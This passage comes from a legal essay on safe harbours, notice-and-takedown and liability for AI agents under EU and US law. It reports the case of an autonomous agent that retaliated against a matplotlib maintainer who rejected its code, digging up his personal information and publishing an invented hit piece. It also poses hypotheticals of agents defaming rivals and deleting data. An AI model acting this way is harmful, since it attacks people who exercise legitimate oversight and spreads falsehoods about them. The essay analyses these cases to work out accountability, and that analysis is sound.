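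Whether the operator is liable for the brand is a separate question, and the closest case is Getty Images v Stability AI, which the English High Court decided in November 2025. Stability's image generator had produced pictures with watermarks resembling the trade marks of Getty, a photo agency. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Stability argued that users had complete control over the output. The court disagreed, partly because Stability was responsible for the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model works. Mondaq's *Commentary on the Getty v Stability judgment* adds that Stability had compared itself to a search engine or hosting platform, but the court found "active behaviour".

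The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that users had some control but Stability had the most, since users neither wanted the watermarks nor prompted for them. This reasoning helps the perfume brand, because the shopkeeper did not ask for its name either. But she might well have been pleased to see it, since a famous name helps sell perfume, whereas a watermark spoils a picture. The listing also advertises her goods, while Stability was offering its own model. The judgment does not bind EU courts, and because it concerned infringement, it does not directly address the hosting exemption.

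### The operator steers the agent

Suppose the operator gives the model hidden instructions to prefer marketplaces that pay the operator a commission, and to buy the more expensive advertising package unless the seller has set a limit.

The Coyote test fits this version best. Even on a narrow reading of the judgment, such as Matheson's, a provider can lose the exemption if its algorithm serves the provider's own interest, and a commission is such an interest.

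An instruction in ordinary language less clearly counts as fixing the conditions in advance. If Coyote sets its threshold at five objections, the fifth objection always removes the report. An instruction to "prefer" certain marketplaces only makes the model more likely to select them. Still, it would be strange if an operator could regain its neutrality by using such an instruction instead of a numerical threshold.

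An operator's steering of its agent may have nothing to do with the infringement. If the operator steers the agent to a particular marketplace because of a commission, that explains why the listing appeared there, but not why it mentions a luxury brand. An operator that told its agent to mention famous brands because such listings sell faster would have come close to choosing the infringement. Both operators get the same result under the Coyote test because both control how the listing goes out, but a court deciding liability would surely distinguish between them.

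The shopkeeper may also have a complaint, because she paid for the expensive package. The safe harbour would be irrelevant to that complaint, which concerns how the operator treated her as a customer.

### Another company's agent writes the text

Agents can pass work to other agents. Suppose the operator's agent sends a short brief to a copywriting agent run by a second company. The copywriting agent returns a finished listing that names the luxury brand, and the first agent posts it unchanged.

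The hosting exemption covers information provided by a recipient of the operator's service. The copywriting company wrote the text, but it is the operator's supplier, so the exemption would not cover the text. Similarly, a newspaper that buys an article from a freelancer does not become the article's host. This too is an inference, but it follows closely from the wording of Article 6.

A court could find that the copywriting company also had an active role, because its system chose the brand and its customer, the operator, provided only the brief. But finding that both companies had an active role would not help the court decide which of them should be held responsible for the listing. The copywriting company chose the brand but could not take the listing down, while the operator could have checked the text but did not write it.

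The test is harder to apply to the developers of the underlying models. Bassini and Palumbo point out in Verfassungsblog that the AI Act's rules on risks from general-purpose models apply before other companies build those models into products, and that a product's other parts also affect its risks. A developer can train a model to be careful with brand names, but only someone further down the supply chain can check a particular listing before it goes live.

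### She runs the model on her own computer

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. If the shopkeeper runs such a model at home, with free software that lets it use her browser, she is both user and operator. No one else stores her instructions, so there is no provider on her side of the transaction to apply the active-role test to.

The website from which she downloaded the model is still a host, since it stores the weights at the developer's request, much as a web host stores any other file. Its exemption would cover the model, not her listing.

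The trade mark owner can sue the shopkeeper, whose name is on the seller account. A claim against the developer is much harder, because the developer provides her no ongoing service and cannot see or stop her copy of the model. Mondaq suggests that, after Getty, making a model available may itself count as using a trade mark. This is easier to accept for a watermark the model reproduces from its training images than for a brand an agent picks while trying to sell someone's perfume.

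This version works because there is a shopkeeper, but somebody could run the same agent from a rented server under a false name. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that position. She concludes that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real problem is enforcement. A better definition of "active" would not solve that problem either.

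### Why the test might fit

Many of the seemingly new issues with agents already arose in the platform cases. For example, operators will nearly always be able to say that nobody read the listing, but the Court of Justice has already rejected that defence because control is enough for an active role, even without awareness.

The test also applies to each offer separately, which suits a product that people use in very different ways. A customer might dictate one listing to an agent, then tell the same agent to sell something else for the best price. The test can protect the operator from liability for the first listing but not the second, whereas a rule that classified whole companies or products would have to treat both alike.

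The best reason to extend the Coyote reasoning to agents is that if unpredictability counted as a lack of control, the company with the least predictable agent would have the best claim to protection. A language model's choices are much harder to predict than the effect of Coyote's threshold, but in both cases a company configured the system, runs it and can change it.

### Why it might not

The most basic objection is that the active-role test is rarely needed for AI agents. In Coyote, drivers sent the reports and the algorithm decided what happened to them. When an agent writes the listing, there is no earlier item towards which the operator could have been neutral. The operator already falls outside the definition of hosting, so that result is wrongly attributed to the active-role test.

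This objection does not help operators, who have no exemption either way. It matters more for tasks between faithful translation and free invention, where a court must decide how much of the text is still the user's. Asking who controlled the text does little to help the court decide, because the operator's system produces every word even in a faithful translation.

In Coyote, Advocate General Szpunar offered the CJEU a more useful test, which asks whether users' individual contributions are still identifiable. A German translation of the shopkeeper's Polish text would pass, but a listing written from a one-line goal would not. The judges left this idea out of their reasoning, as EFF notes. The test works less well if the agent adds a luxury brand's name to a text the shopkeeper otherwise wrote herself. Her contribution would still be identifiable, even though the brand owner is complaining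 about the one word the agent added.

Another objection is that developers do not control what the agent does with these 200 bottles, because training only changes how likely some outputs are across millions of uses. One reply is that a casino controls the odds of a roulette wheel without deciding where the ball lands, and that setting the conditions was enough in Coyote. But a developer sets conditions for every product built on its model. If this alone counted as control over each item, the developer would control every email and every purchase, and control could no longer be used to distinguish a developer that trained its model to misuse brands from one that trained its model to avoid misusing them.

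In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) see a similar difficulty in copyright. They argue that comparing one output with one original makes little sense for a program that can generate endless new works, and they would ask whether the company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement. If they are right, the offer-by-offer approach works well for judging an operator's part in one listing but poorly for judging a developer's general choices.

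Control is also divided among the shopkeeper, the operator, the developer and sometimes another company's agent. A court could apply the test to each company in turn, but the test was designed to decide whether one company keeps its exemption. It provides no way to compare several companies that all had some control.

Finally, the test may not distinguish active agents from neutral ones. In his commentary for Linklaters, Church says that little is left of the hosting defence after Coyote. That is probably an exaggeration for platforms, but it is closer to the truth for agents, because people use agents to make choices for them. Of the five versions, only the dictated listing leaves the operator with a good claim to protection.

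The active-role test can be right even if it gives the same answer for nearly every agent. Perhaps most agents are not intermediaries, and a court would be correct to refuse their operators the exemption. But the refusal would settle little, because the court would still have to decide whether the shopkeeper, the operator or the developer is liable.

### Does closer supervision cost an operator its protection?

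Suppose two operators offer the same agent. One has a second model read every listing before it goes live and sends doubtful ones to its staff. The other lets every listing go live unread. The active-role test is based on knowledge and control, and the careful operator has more of both, so it seems to have the weaker claim to the exemption.

The active-role test gives operators of most agents little reason to avoid supervising them. If the agent chose the brand and wrote the text, the operator has no exemption to protect, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. An operator that supervises its agent can lose only the protection it would otherwise have had, mainly for listings that users dictate and files they upload. The incentive to stay ignorant would return in full if courts treated an agent's text as the user's information.

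Under Article 7 of the DSA, a provider does not lose the exemptions solely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content or takes measures to remove it, provided it acts diligently and in good faith. The same applies to steps it takes to comply with the law. An operator that scanned its customers' dictated listings for counterfeit goods would therefore have a good argument for remaining a host.

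Commentators disagree about how far Article 7 goes. Van de Kerkhof says it preserves the exemption even when an investigation leads to an active role that would normally end it. Aleksandra Kuczerawy, whom he quotes, thinks voluntary action "neither guarantees" neutrality nor rules it out. The word "solely" in Article 7 supports her, since a provider may be active for some other reason, such as having written the advertisement. On either view, Article 7 can only preserve an exemption that the operator was otherwise eligible for.

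It also covers only the search for illegal content, and much of the supervision that agents need has a different aim. An operator may want to know whether the agent has misread the goal, is about to order 2,000 bottles when the customer needs 200, or has written a clumsy description. These checks improve the product, but they aren't obviously a search for illegal content. They resemble YouTube's partner review, which was partly about quality but still gave Google knowledge of the channels.

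The conditions of good faith and diligence raise further doubts. Under recital 26, a provider must act objectively, proportionately and without discrimination, and take account of everyone's legitimate interests. An operator whose filter stopped only listings that competed with its own shop would presumably not meet this standard. Van de Kerkhof also reports Adriana Berbec's question of whether a host is diligent if it removes some illegal items after a notice but misses identical ones. This question matters for a model that checks thousands of listings a day, because it will miss some.

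Operators can also ask users to approve the agent's work. If the shopkeeper sees the finished listing and clicks "approve", the operator has a better argument that the text is hers, because she had a chance to remove the brand. The argument is weaker if she approves 40 long listings in a minute than if she approves one short one. But her approval would not make the operator neutral. eBay's help to sellers counted as an active role even though they were offering their own goods and presumably accepted the improved presentation.

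### Who selected the harmful element?

The courts in Roommates.com, GEMA and Getty each paid attention to where the unlawful part of the content came from, which suggests a narrower question than who controlled the listing.

A court could apply the same approach to agents by identifying the element that causes the harm and asking who selected it. If the shopkeeper specified the brand, she selected it, but if she asked only for the best price, the agent's system did. If she falsely said that the bottles were unopened, the lie is hers even if the agent improved her wording. This avoids the strange result under the eBay rule. An instruction such as "make it sound like a designer perfume" falls in between, and a court could say so without calling the operator wholly neutral or wholly active.

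Taylor Wessing notes that Getty leaves it unclear who uses the mark when a user specifically asks for it. The Court of Justice may soon consider a similar point in copyright law. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, is suing Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot. According to IP Stars, the Hungarian court has asked, among other questions, whether Google reproduces an article when the user's instruction matches the article's text or refers to it. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, treats the question as relevant to the dispute. The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his general advice that a chatbot's retrieval and reuse of press articles may infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances. The Court has not yet ruled, and its decision will concern infringement, not the hosting exemption.

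Asking who selected the harmful element is less useful when no single element causes the harm, as when a true sentence and an innocent photograph together give a false impression. The question also helps a court decide between the user and the system more than between the companies behind the system. If the court finds that the agent chose the brand, it must still decide whether the operator or the developer is responsible.

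Ayres and Balkin's approach is more helpful on that point. Because much of the law depends on intentions, which AI programs lack, they would hold the people and companies behind a program to objective standards such as reasonable care. They would also presume that the program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

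Ayres and Balkin would also give each company a duty that depends on its role. One company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may offer it to the public. They compare these companies to firms that make a product together. For defamation, the designers' duties would include choosing training material carefully and testing, filtering and updating the system. In the perfume case, the developer might be responsible for a model that often attaches famous names to unbranded goods, and the operator for letting it publish unchecked listings.

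Ayres and Balkin's account of the user fits agents less well. They say that users should take care over what they ask for and whether to publish the result, and that for now users should verify it first. This assumes that someone reads the output and then decides whether to publish it, but the shopkeeper delegated both steps. Treating delegation without a final check as careless would make many people careless for using the product as its maker intended. Ayres and Balkin expected that users might one day reasonably rely on better models, and agents make it urgent to know when such reliance becomes reasonable.

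They also propose a different kind of safe harbour. An AI company that took reasonable steps against copyright infringement, such as filtering prompts and outputs, would have a fair use defence even if some infringing outputs got through. This would reverse the incentive problem, because supervising the system would help the company qualify for protection instead of putting that protection at risk. People whose work the system copied despite these precautions would bear the loss. Courts would also have to judge whether a company's filters were good enough, which is harder than checking whether a host removed an item after a notice. Van de Kerkhof similarly wants to deny the existing exemption to hosts that neglect their duties under the DSA.

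Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose several factors, rather than a single rule, for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They separate the attribution of that conduct from the system's legal status. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of their view, a court could attribute the conduct to developers, deployers, integrators or users. The answer could therefore differ between defamation and trade mark law, where infringement doesn't usually depend on intention. However, an operator would find it hard to predict the result before releasing its product.

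Schneier (2026) proposes a simpler rule in *AI and Liability*. He argues that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it, and that the law should hold a company responsible for its software as it would for its staff. This works well for Air Canada's chatbot or Google's AI Overviews, where one company deploys the system and speaks through it. It works less well in the perfume case, where both the shopkeeper and the operator arguably deployed the agent. Schneier himself asks whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want.

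A last group of proposals would change the agents. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing agents to obey human laws. This approach focuses on the general tendencies that a developer can influence, and a model that refused to put a luxury brand on unrelated perfume would prevent a lawsuit over that use. But the agent would need to determine when mentioning a brand is unlawful. Resellers are often allowed to name the brand of genuine goods. L'Oréal's dispute with eBay also depended partly on whether bottles were testers, which an agent working from a stock list may be unable to find out.

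## Can notice-and-takedown work for what an agent does?

When the owner of the luxury trade mark finds the perfume listing, its quickest remedy is to ask the marketplace to take the listing down. It doesn't have to establish whether the shopkeeper or her agent chose the brand, and the marketplace can comply without admitting wrongdoing. A similar procedure for agents could stop the harm while the parties argue about whose act caused it. But legislators designed notice-and-takedown for stored items, and much of what an agent does leaves nothing stored to remove.

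### How notices work in the EU

The DSA's version, notice and action, applies to every host. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report "specific items of information" electronically. For the perfume listing, the procedure would run like this:

1. The trade mark owner sends the marketplace a notice. It explains why the listing is illegal, gives its exact electronic location, such as a URL, and includes a name, an email address and a statement of good faith.
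2. The marketplace confirms receipt and makes a timely, diligent and objective decision. It must tell the trade mark owner the result, and whether it used software to reach it.
3. If the marketplace removes the listing, it gives the shopkeeper a statement of reasons, with the facts, the legal ground and the ways to object (Article 17).
4. Either side can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the new decision, so software alone cannot dispose of the complaint (Article 20). An out-of-court body can then review the dispute, but cannot impose a binding settlement.

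As in the YouTube judgment, a notice gives the marketplace knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice containing only the statement "this listing uses our name" would probably not be enough, because resellers of genuine goods are often allowed to use the name.

All but the smallest platforms have further duties under Articles 22 and 23, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces. They must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise and independence. After a warning, they must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. The rule on unfounded notices exists because a false notice is an easy way to remove a competitor's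 lawful listing.

Notice-and-takedown is poorly suited to an agent's operator. Article 16 requires an operator that hosts its customers' files to accept notices about those files, but not about what its agent writes or does. A complaint such as "your agent keeps emailing our customers" identifies an activity rather than a stored item.

Article 18 suits agents better because it requires hosts to report acts. A host that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities, even if the crime is still under way or only likely to happen. But this duty covers few of the things that go wrong when an agent shops or handles email.

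### How notices work in the US

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act works similarly but covers only copyright. The photographer whose picture the shopkeeper's agent copied from her website can send the marketplace a notice that identifies the picture and its location, and confirms under penalty of perjury that she may act for the copyright owner. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the marketplace must then expeditiously remove the picture and promptly notify the user who uploaded it. If the user sends a counter-notice calling the removal a mistake, the marketplace restores the picture after 10 to 14 business days, unless the photographer sues.

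The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls notice-and-takedown a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies. Services do not have to monitor what users upload, and in return they cooperate with copyright owners who complain.

The agent's operator would have trouble qualifying for protection under section 512, because the hosting provision covers storage "at the direction of a user" and the shopkeeper never selected the picture. Section 512 covers only copyright, so neither the trade mark owner nor the rival dealer whom the agent's email accused of selling fakes can use it. American law has no equivalent procedure for defamation.

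Congress added a faster procedure for intimate images in the Take It Down Act of 2025. A person whose intimate image appears online without consent can ask a platform to remove it, even if the image is an AI forgery. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry user-generated content have had to comply within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule. The Act has no counter-notice procedure, so a person whose lawful picture is removed has fewer ways to object than under section 512.

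The Act would help a woman whose altered photograph Grok had posted on X, because Grok's reply is an item on a platform. It would help less if another user made the same request an hour later, because the model would produce a new picture, not an identical copy of the first.

### Cox v Sony: notices without liability

The risk of liability for ignoring notices gives a host a reason to act on them. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court removed much of that risk in copyright law.

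The case concerned Cox, an internet provider. Over two years it received at least 163,148 infringement notices but cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. The appeals court rejected one ground for the verdict, vicarious liability, but accepted that Cox had contributed to the infringement by continuing to serve people it knew were infringing.

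The Supreme Court reversed that finding. Crouch's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that a provider is not liable for its users' infringement simply because it knows about it and keeps providing the service. The claimant must prove intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) adds that a claimant can do this only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it.

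Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but not the reasoning. According to Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*, Sotomayor thought the majority had unnecessarily limited other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie still expects most services to follow section 512 for additional protection. That seems sensible, because Cox left direct and vicarious liability in place. But a company that ignores a notice now risks much less in the US than in the EU, where it can lose its exemption and may then face broader national rules on helping an infringer.

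For agents, a copyright notice may change little whoever made the copy. If a court decides that the operator's system selected and copied the photograph, the operator has infringed directly, and the photographer needs no notice to sue. If the court decides that the shopkeeper made the copy, the photographer could send 100 notices about the same agent and still have no contributory claim, unless the operator encouraged such copying or built the service for it. (Trade mark law has its own test for helping an infringer, and it is unclear how far courts will extend Cox to it.)

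### What a takedown needs

Notice-and-takedown presupposes an item that persists long enough for someone to report it and has an address where the host can find it. The host must also be able to remove it without removing anything else, and it must stay removed. A listing on a marketplace usually meets all these conditions, but many of an agent's acts do not:

| What the agent did | Does an item persist? | Does it have an address? | Can someone remove it alone? | Will it stay removed? |
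|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published a post | Yes | Usually a URL | Yes | Not if the agent posts again |
| Completed a purchase | Only as a record | An order number | No, since a refund affects the seller | Usually, after a refund |
| Deleted a database | No | Only the place where it was | There is nothing to remove | The agent could delete a restored copy |
| Is still running a task | Yes, but it keeps changing | An internal task number, at most | No, since stopping it also ends harmless steps | Not if the user restarts it |
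| Tends to repeat a mistake | Yes, as a disposition of the model | No | No, since training affects other behaviour | Nobody can be sure |

Deletion is the wrong remedy for many acts, including the purchase. If the agent orders 2,000 bottles instead of 200, the operator can delete its record of the order, but the supplier will still deliver the bottles and want payment. Undoing the order requires the cooperation of the supplier, which has done nothing wrong.

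Taking something down can't restore the deleted database. The shopkeeper needs a backup, and whoever holds it may have no connection with the agent's operator. A notice can still help if it leads the operator to withdraw the agent's access before the agent deletes anything else.

When a task is still running, a notice can prevent part of the harm. Suppose the agent has sent the false accusation about the rival dealer to two of six wholesalers when the dealer finds out. The operator can stop the remaining four emails, but only if the dealer contacts the operator within minutes. The dealer may not know that an agent sent the emails or whose agent it was. A procedure that gives the operator even 48 hours to act would be far too slow.

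### The Munich notices

In the case about Google's AI Overviews, the publishers' lawyers notified Google by letter and email on 2 February 2026 about the generated overview that had linked their clients to scams. According to LG München I (2026), Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and referred the lawyers to an online form. They resubmitted the complaint through the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

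In between, according to the publishers, a search on 10 February produced another overview with similar main points. PPC Land's timeline lists this as fact, but the judgment records it as the publishers' allegation. Later searches produced different texts, one of which explicitly warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

An AI Overview has no stable URL. Google objected that the publishers' application did not say which search terms it covered, but the judges found the application precise enough because it reproduced the false texts. Reproducing the text works for a court order, but it is less useful to an employee handling a notice, who may run the same search and see a harmless answer.

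The parties also disagreed about how much a notice must prove. Google said it could not tell at a glance whether the publishers were connected to the companies named in the overview. The judges had refused to limit the duty to check to cases of obvious violations, and they noted that Google had not compared the overview with its sources even after the notices. Their approach burdens the complainant less than Article 16(3) of the DSA does.

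Google argued that the dispute was over because machine learning had revised the overview and the text no longer appeared. The judges disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition and because, even by Google's own account, its algorithms might show the same claims again.

The missing undertaking would have counted against a newspaper too, since German courts generally presume that someone who has made an unlawful statement may repeat it. The risk that a statement will reappear after it is removed is more specific to generated text, because unlike a newspaper's deleted article, the statement may be generated again for the next reader.

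SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) concludes that switching off a particular answer is not enough because the AI is a "black box". That phrase is the law firm's, and the judges' reasoning was narrower. TCI Law infers from the changed overviews that Google was apparently able to stop the statements. That may be right, but it is unclear whether anyone at Google acted on the notices or the text changed for some other reason.

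### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Unlike the Munich publishers, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software matplotlib, did not know whom to notify. In February 2026 he rejected a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project required the involvement of a human who understood the code. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

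The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines. Its operator came forward anonymously about a week later and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently and had answered most of its questions in a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". In a later post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh put the probability that the agent had acted without an order to attack him at 75%. He put the probability that the operator had directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human had pretended to be an AI at 5%.

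Shambaugh could have tried to notify several parties, each of which controlled something different:

- **GitHub** hosted the blog and the agent's account. It could have removed the post, the blog or the account, but not stopped the software from opening an account elsewhere. For a European claimant, the post would have been an ordinary subject for a DSA notice. In the US, Section 230 would probably have protected GitHub even if it had left the post up.
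- **The operator** could have deleted the post, changed the agent's instructions and switched it off. But nobody knew who the operator was, and the agent continued to run for six days after the attack.
- **The model providers** could have closed the operator's accounts with them. The operator had switched between several providers, so no company saw everything the agent was doing, and Shambaugh could not tell which of them to contact.
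- **OpenClaw's developers** had distributed their software to hundreds of thousands of computers and had no central switch for this agent.

The agent itself may have been the easiest party to reach, because it regularly checked GitHub for messages that mentioned it. It published an apology, but the original post stayed online. An agent's apology therefore does not guarantee a takedown.

The attack also spread beyond the original post. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's second post on the case, reports that the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations he had never written. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Shambaugh also estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent. Removing the blog post would not have removed the news article or changed those commenters' minds.

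Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, but asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would remain. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. That stopped the agent but probably also destroyed the best evidence of whether the operator had told the truth. A procedure for agents should therefore require the operator to keep the logs when stopping a task. Ordinary takedown needs this less, because the person complaining can save a copy of the illegal item.

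### What could take the place of a takedown?

Article 17 of the DSA already mentions restrictions other than removal, such as suspending payments, accounts or a whole service. An operator can do some of these things to an agent, and other companies can do the rest:

| Measure | Who can take it | What it achieves | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a running task | The user or the operator | Prevents the remaining steps | A competitor interrupts a rival's sales |
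| Block a target site or person | The operator, or a website that recognises the agent | Prevents further contact | A company keeps out price comparison or criticism |
| Suspend an account | The operator, the model's provider or the platform | Stops one customer's use of that service | False complaints cut off someone's unrelated work |
| Filter outputs | The operator or the developer | Catches known claims across many customers | A complainant suppresses true statements |
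| Retrain the model | The developer | Makes the behaviour less likely in every product | Organised complainants change what everyone gets |
| Reverse a transaction | The seller, the payment company or the holder of a backup | Restores the money, goods or data | A buyer blames the agent to escape a bad bargain |

Stopping the task is the closest equivalent to a takedown. The operator can stop a task quickly and resume it if the complaint turns out to be false, so it could reasonably act on weaker evidence than a host needs to delete a post. But a pause can cause harm. If the shopkeeper's agent is bidding for stock in an auction that closes in ten minutes, a half-hour pause ends its chance to bid. The operator would have to tell her at once and let her object or finish the task herself.

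Blocking a target is more precise. If a wholesaler complains about the agent's emails, the operator can stop further messages to that address while the agent continues to sell perfume. But a request not to contact someone is very different from a request not to write about them. The rival dealer has a good claim to stop a false accusation, but a much weaker one to stop all the operator's customers from mentioning his shop. An operator that accepted every request not to be mentioned would give companies and politicians a simple way to avoid criticism.

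Suspending accounts, as Sony wanted Cox to do, is similarly blunt. The shopkeeper may use the same agent to answer customers and prepare her tax return. Suspending her account after one disputed listing would stop that work too, and someone determined to cause trouble could open another account. Article 23 of the DSA is a better model than automatic suspension after a certain number of complaints, because it requires a warning first and applies only to users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content.

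Filters and retraining are meant to keep an agent from repeating a mistake. A filter could block any listing that attached the luxury brand to unbranded perfume, but a simple one would also block listings for genuine bottles. Retraining might help the model distinguish the two, but it would also change the model for users unconnected to the dispute. It also takes time, and a complainant has no practical way to check whether it has worked. Retraining would make more sense after many similar reports than after a single notice from a trade mark owner.

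Reversing a transaction requires more evidence than a pause does, because the seller or another third party bears part of the cost. The supplier of the 2,000 bottles may have turned away other customers or paid for transport. If the operator refunded the shopkeeper itself, the supplier could keep the sale and the operator would bear the cost, but this would compensate the shopkeeper without reversing the transaction.

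None of these measures corrects a false statement that people have already read. The operator could have the agent send the two wholesalers a correction, which would help the rival dealer more than deleting the emails from the shopkeeper's outbox. Similarly, the later AI Overview in the Munich case included a warning not to confuse the two companies.

### Finding the right addressee

All these measures depend on the complainant finding someone who can take them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes shared technical systems for this purpose. An agent could carry an identifier that lets a website see which agent it is dealing with, and perhaps who is responsible for it. The proposal would also let people report incidents and let operators undo some of an agent's actions ("rollbacks").

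With such an identifier, the wholesaler who received the false email could report it directly to the operator, quoting the identifier and the time of the message. The operator could look up the task, pause it and pass the complaint on to the shopkeeper, much as a host passes on a complaint about an upload. It would not have to tell the wholesaler the shopkeeper's name.

Identifiers would help less with people who want to stay hidden. MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent its own accounts and used several model providers, and would presumably not have registered it voluntarily. GitHub could refuse agents without an identifier, but it would first have to recognise them as agents, and a strict check would also burden people with good reasons to be anonymous. Some companies also have commercial reasons to avoid identifying their agents, as Perplexity did with its shopping agent.

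A report about one email does not necessarily reach the developer whose model keeps producing such emails. Shayne Longpre and colleagues address this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) by proposing standard reports for flaws in general-purpose AI, modelled on software vulnerability reports. They also call for a shared system that would pass each report to all the companies the flaw might affect, and for legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

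Unlike a takedown notice, a flaw report describes behaviour that somebody can reproduce. For example, someone might report that a model often adds famous brands to listings for unbranded perfume, and include 20 prompts that show it. That could help a developer fix the problem, but it would tell a marketplace very little about which listings to remove. The trade mark owner would need to send a takedown notice to get an existing listing removed, as well as a flaw report to prevent more.

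### Stay-down and general monitoring

A court can also order a host to keep content from returning. In Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland (C-18/18, 2019), an Austrian politician sued over a Facebook post that insulted her. The Court of Justice held that a national court may order a host to remove identical posts, whoever publishes them. The order may also cover equivalent posts if their message is essentially the same and the order specifies what to look for, such as the name of the person concerned. It must also allow the host to find those posts with automated tools, without assessing each one itself.

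Those limits follow from the ban on general monitoring, now in Article 8 of the DSA, which also rules out a general duty to search actively for signs of illegal activity. A court may still order a host to look for something specific.

A stay-down order works well for copies but less well for an agent, which may word the same accusation differently each time without anyone trying to evade the filter. Suppose a court has prohibited the claim that the rival dealer sells fakes. A filter will easily find "his perfume is fake". But the next email might advise a wholesaler to "ask him where the bottles come from", and whether that conveys the same message depends on the rest of the email. Under the Glawischnig-Piesczek judgment, a host does not have to make that kind of assessment.

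The operator may not be able to rely on this limit, because Article 8 protects only intermediaries. If the agent wrote the accusation itself, the operator is probably not an intermediary for that email, so Article 8 would not prevent a court from ordering the operator to check everything the agent writes about the dealer. The Munich injunction already puts Google in a similar position. It prohibits Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, so Google has to find its own way to avoid repeating them.

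Such an order would still have to be proportionate, and it would be hard to limit to the agent's own words. If the shopkeeper dictates an email about the dealer, the operator may be a mere conduit for it, and Article 8 would then bar a general duty to monitor such messages. But dictated and generated emails are sent from the same account, and a filter that checks only the finished text cannot distinguish them. To apply the law correctly, the operator would have to record which words came from the shopkeeper and which from the model.

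## What liability applies when there is no safe harbour?

A court order that stops an agent from repeating an accusation does not compensate the rival perfume dealer for the customers he has already lost. To get damages, he needs a rule that makes someone liable for the accusation. If the operator has no safe harbour, the court can consider whether such a rule applies to the operator, but may still find that the operator owes him nothing.

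The rule depends mostly on the kind of harm. Suppose the shopkeeper has also connected her agent to her laptop and to the heating in her flat:

| What the agent does | Who suffers | Likeliest claim in the EU | Likeliest claim in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a luxury brand in the listing | The trade mark owner | Trade mark infringement | Trade mark infringement |
| Tells wholesalers that a rival sells fakes | The rival dealer | Defamation or unfair competition, under national law | Defamation |
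| Orders 2,000 bottles instead of 200 | The shopkeeper | Breach of her contract with the operator | Breach of contract |
| Deletes her family photographs | The shopkeeper | Product liability | Breach of contract, perhaps negligence |
| Turns off the heating, so that a pipe bursts | Her neighbour downstairs | Product liability or fault | Negligence or product liability |

Even a claim that looks simple can fail at this stage. An EU court can order a trade mark infringer to stop whether or not it was at fault. But under the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, the owner is entitled to damages only if the infringer knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it was infringing. An operator that never read the perfume listing would argue that it neither knew nor had reasonable grounds to know, even after losing the hosting exemption.

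### The EU's new product liability rules

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive written with physical goods in mind, and it expressly treats software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or on the supplier's servers.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. An operator therefore can't avoid liability just because nobody predicted what its agent would do.

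The list of losses is much narrower than the definition of a product. The directive covers:

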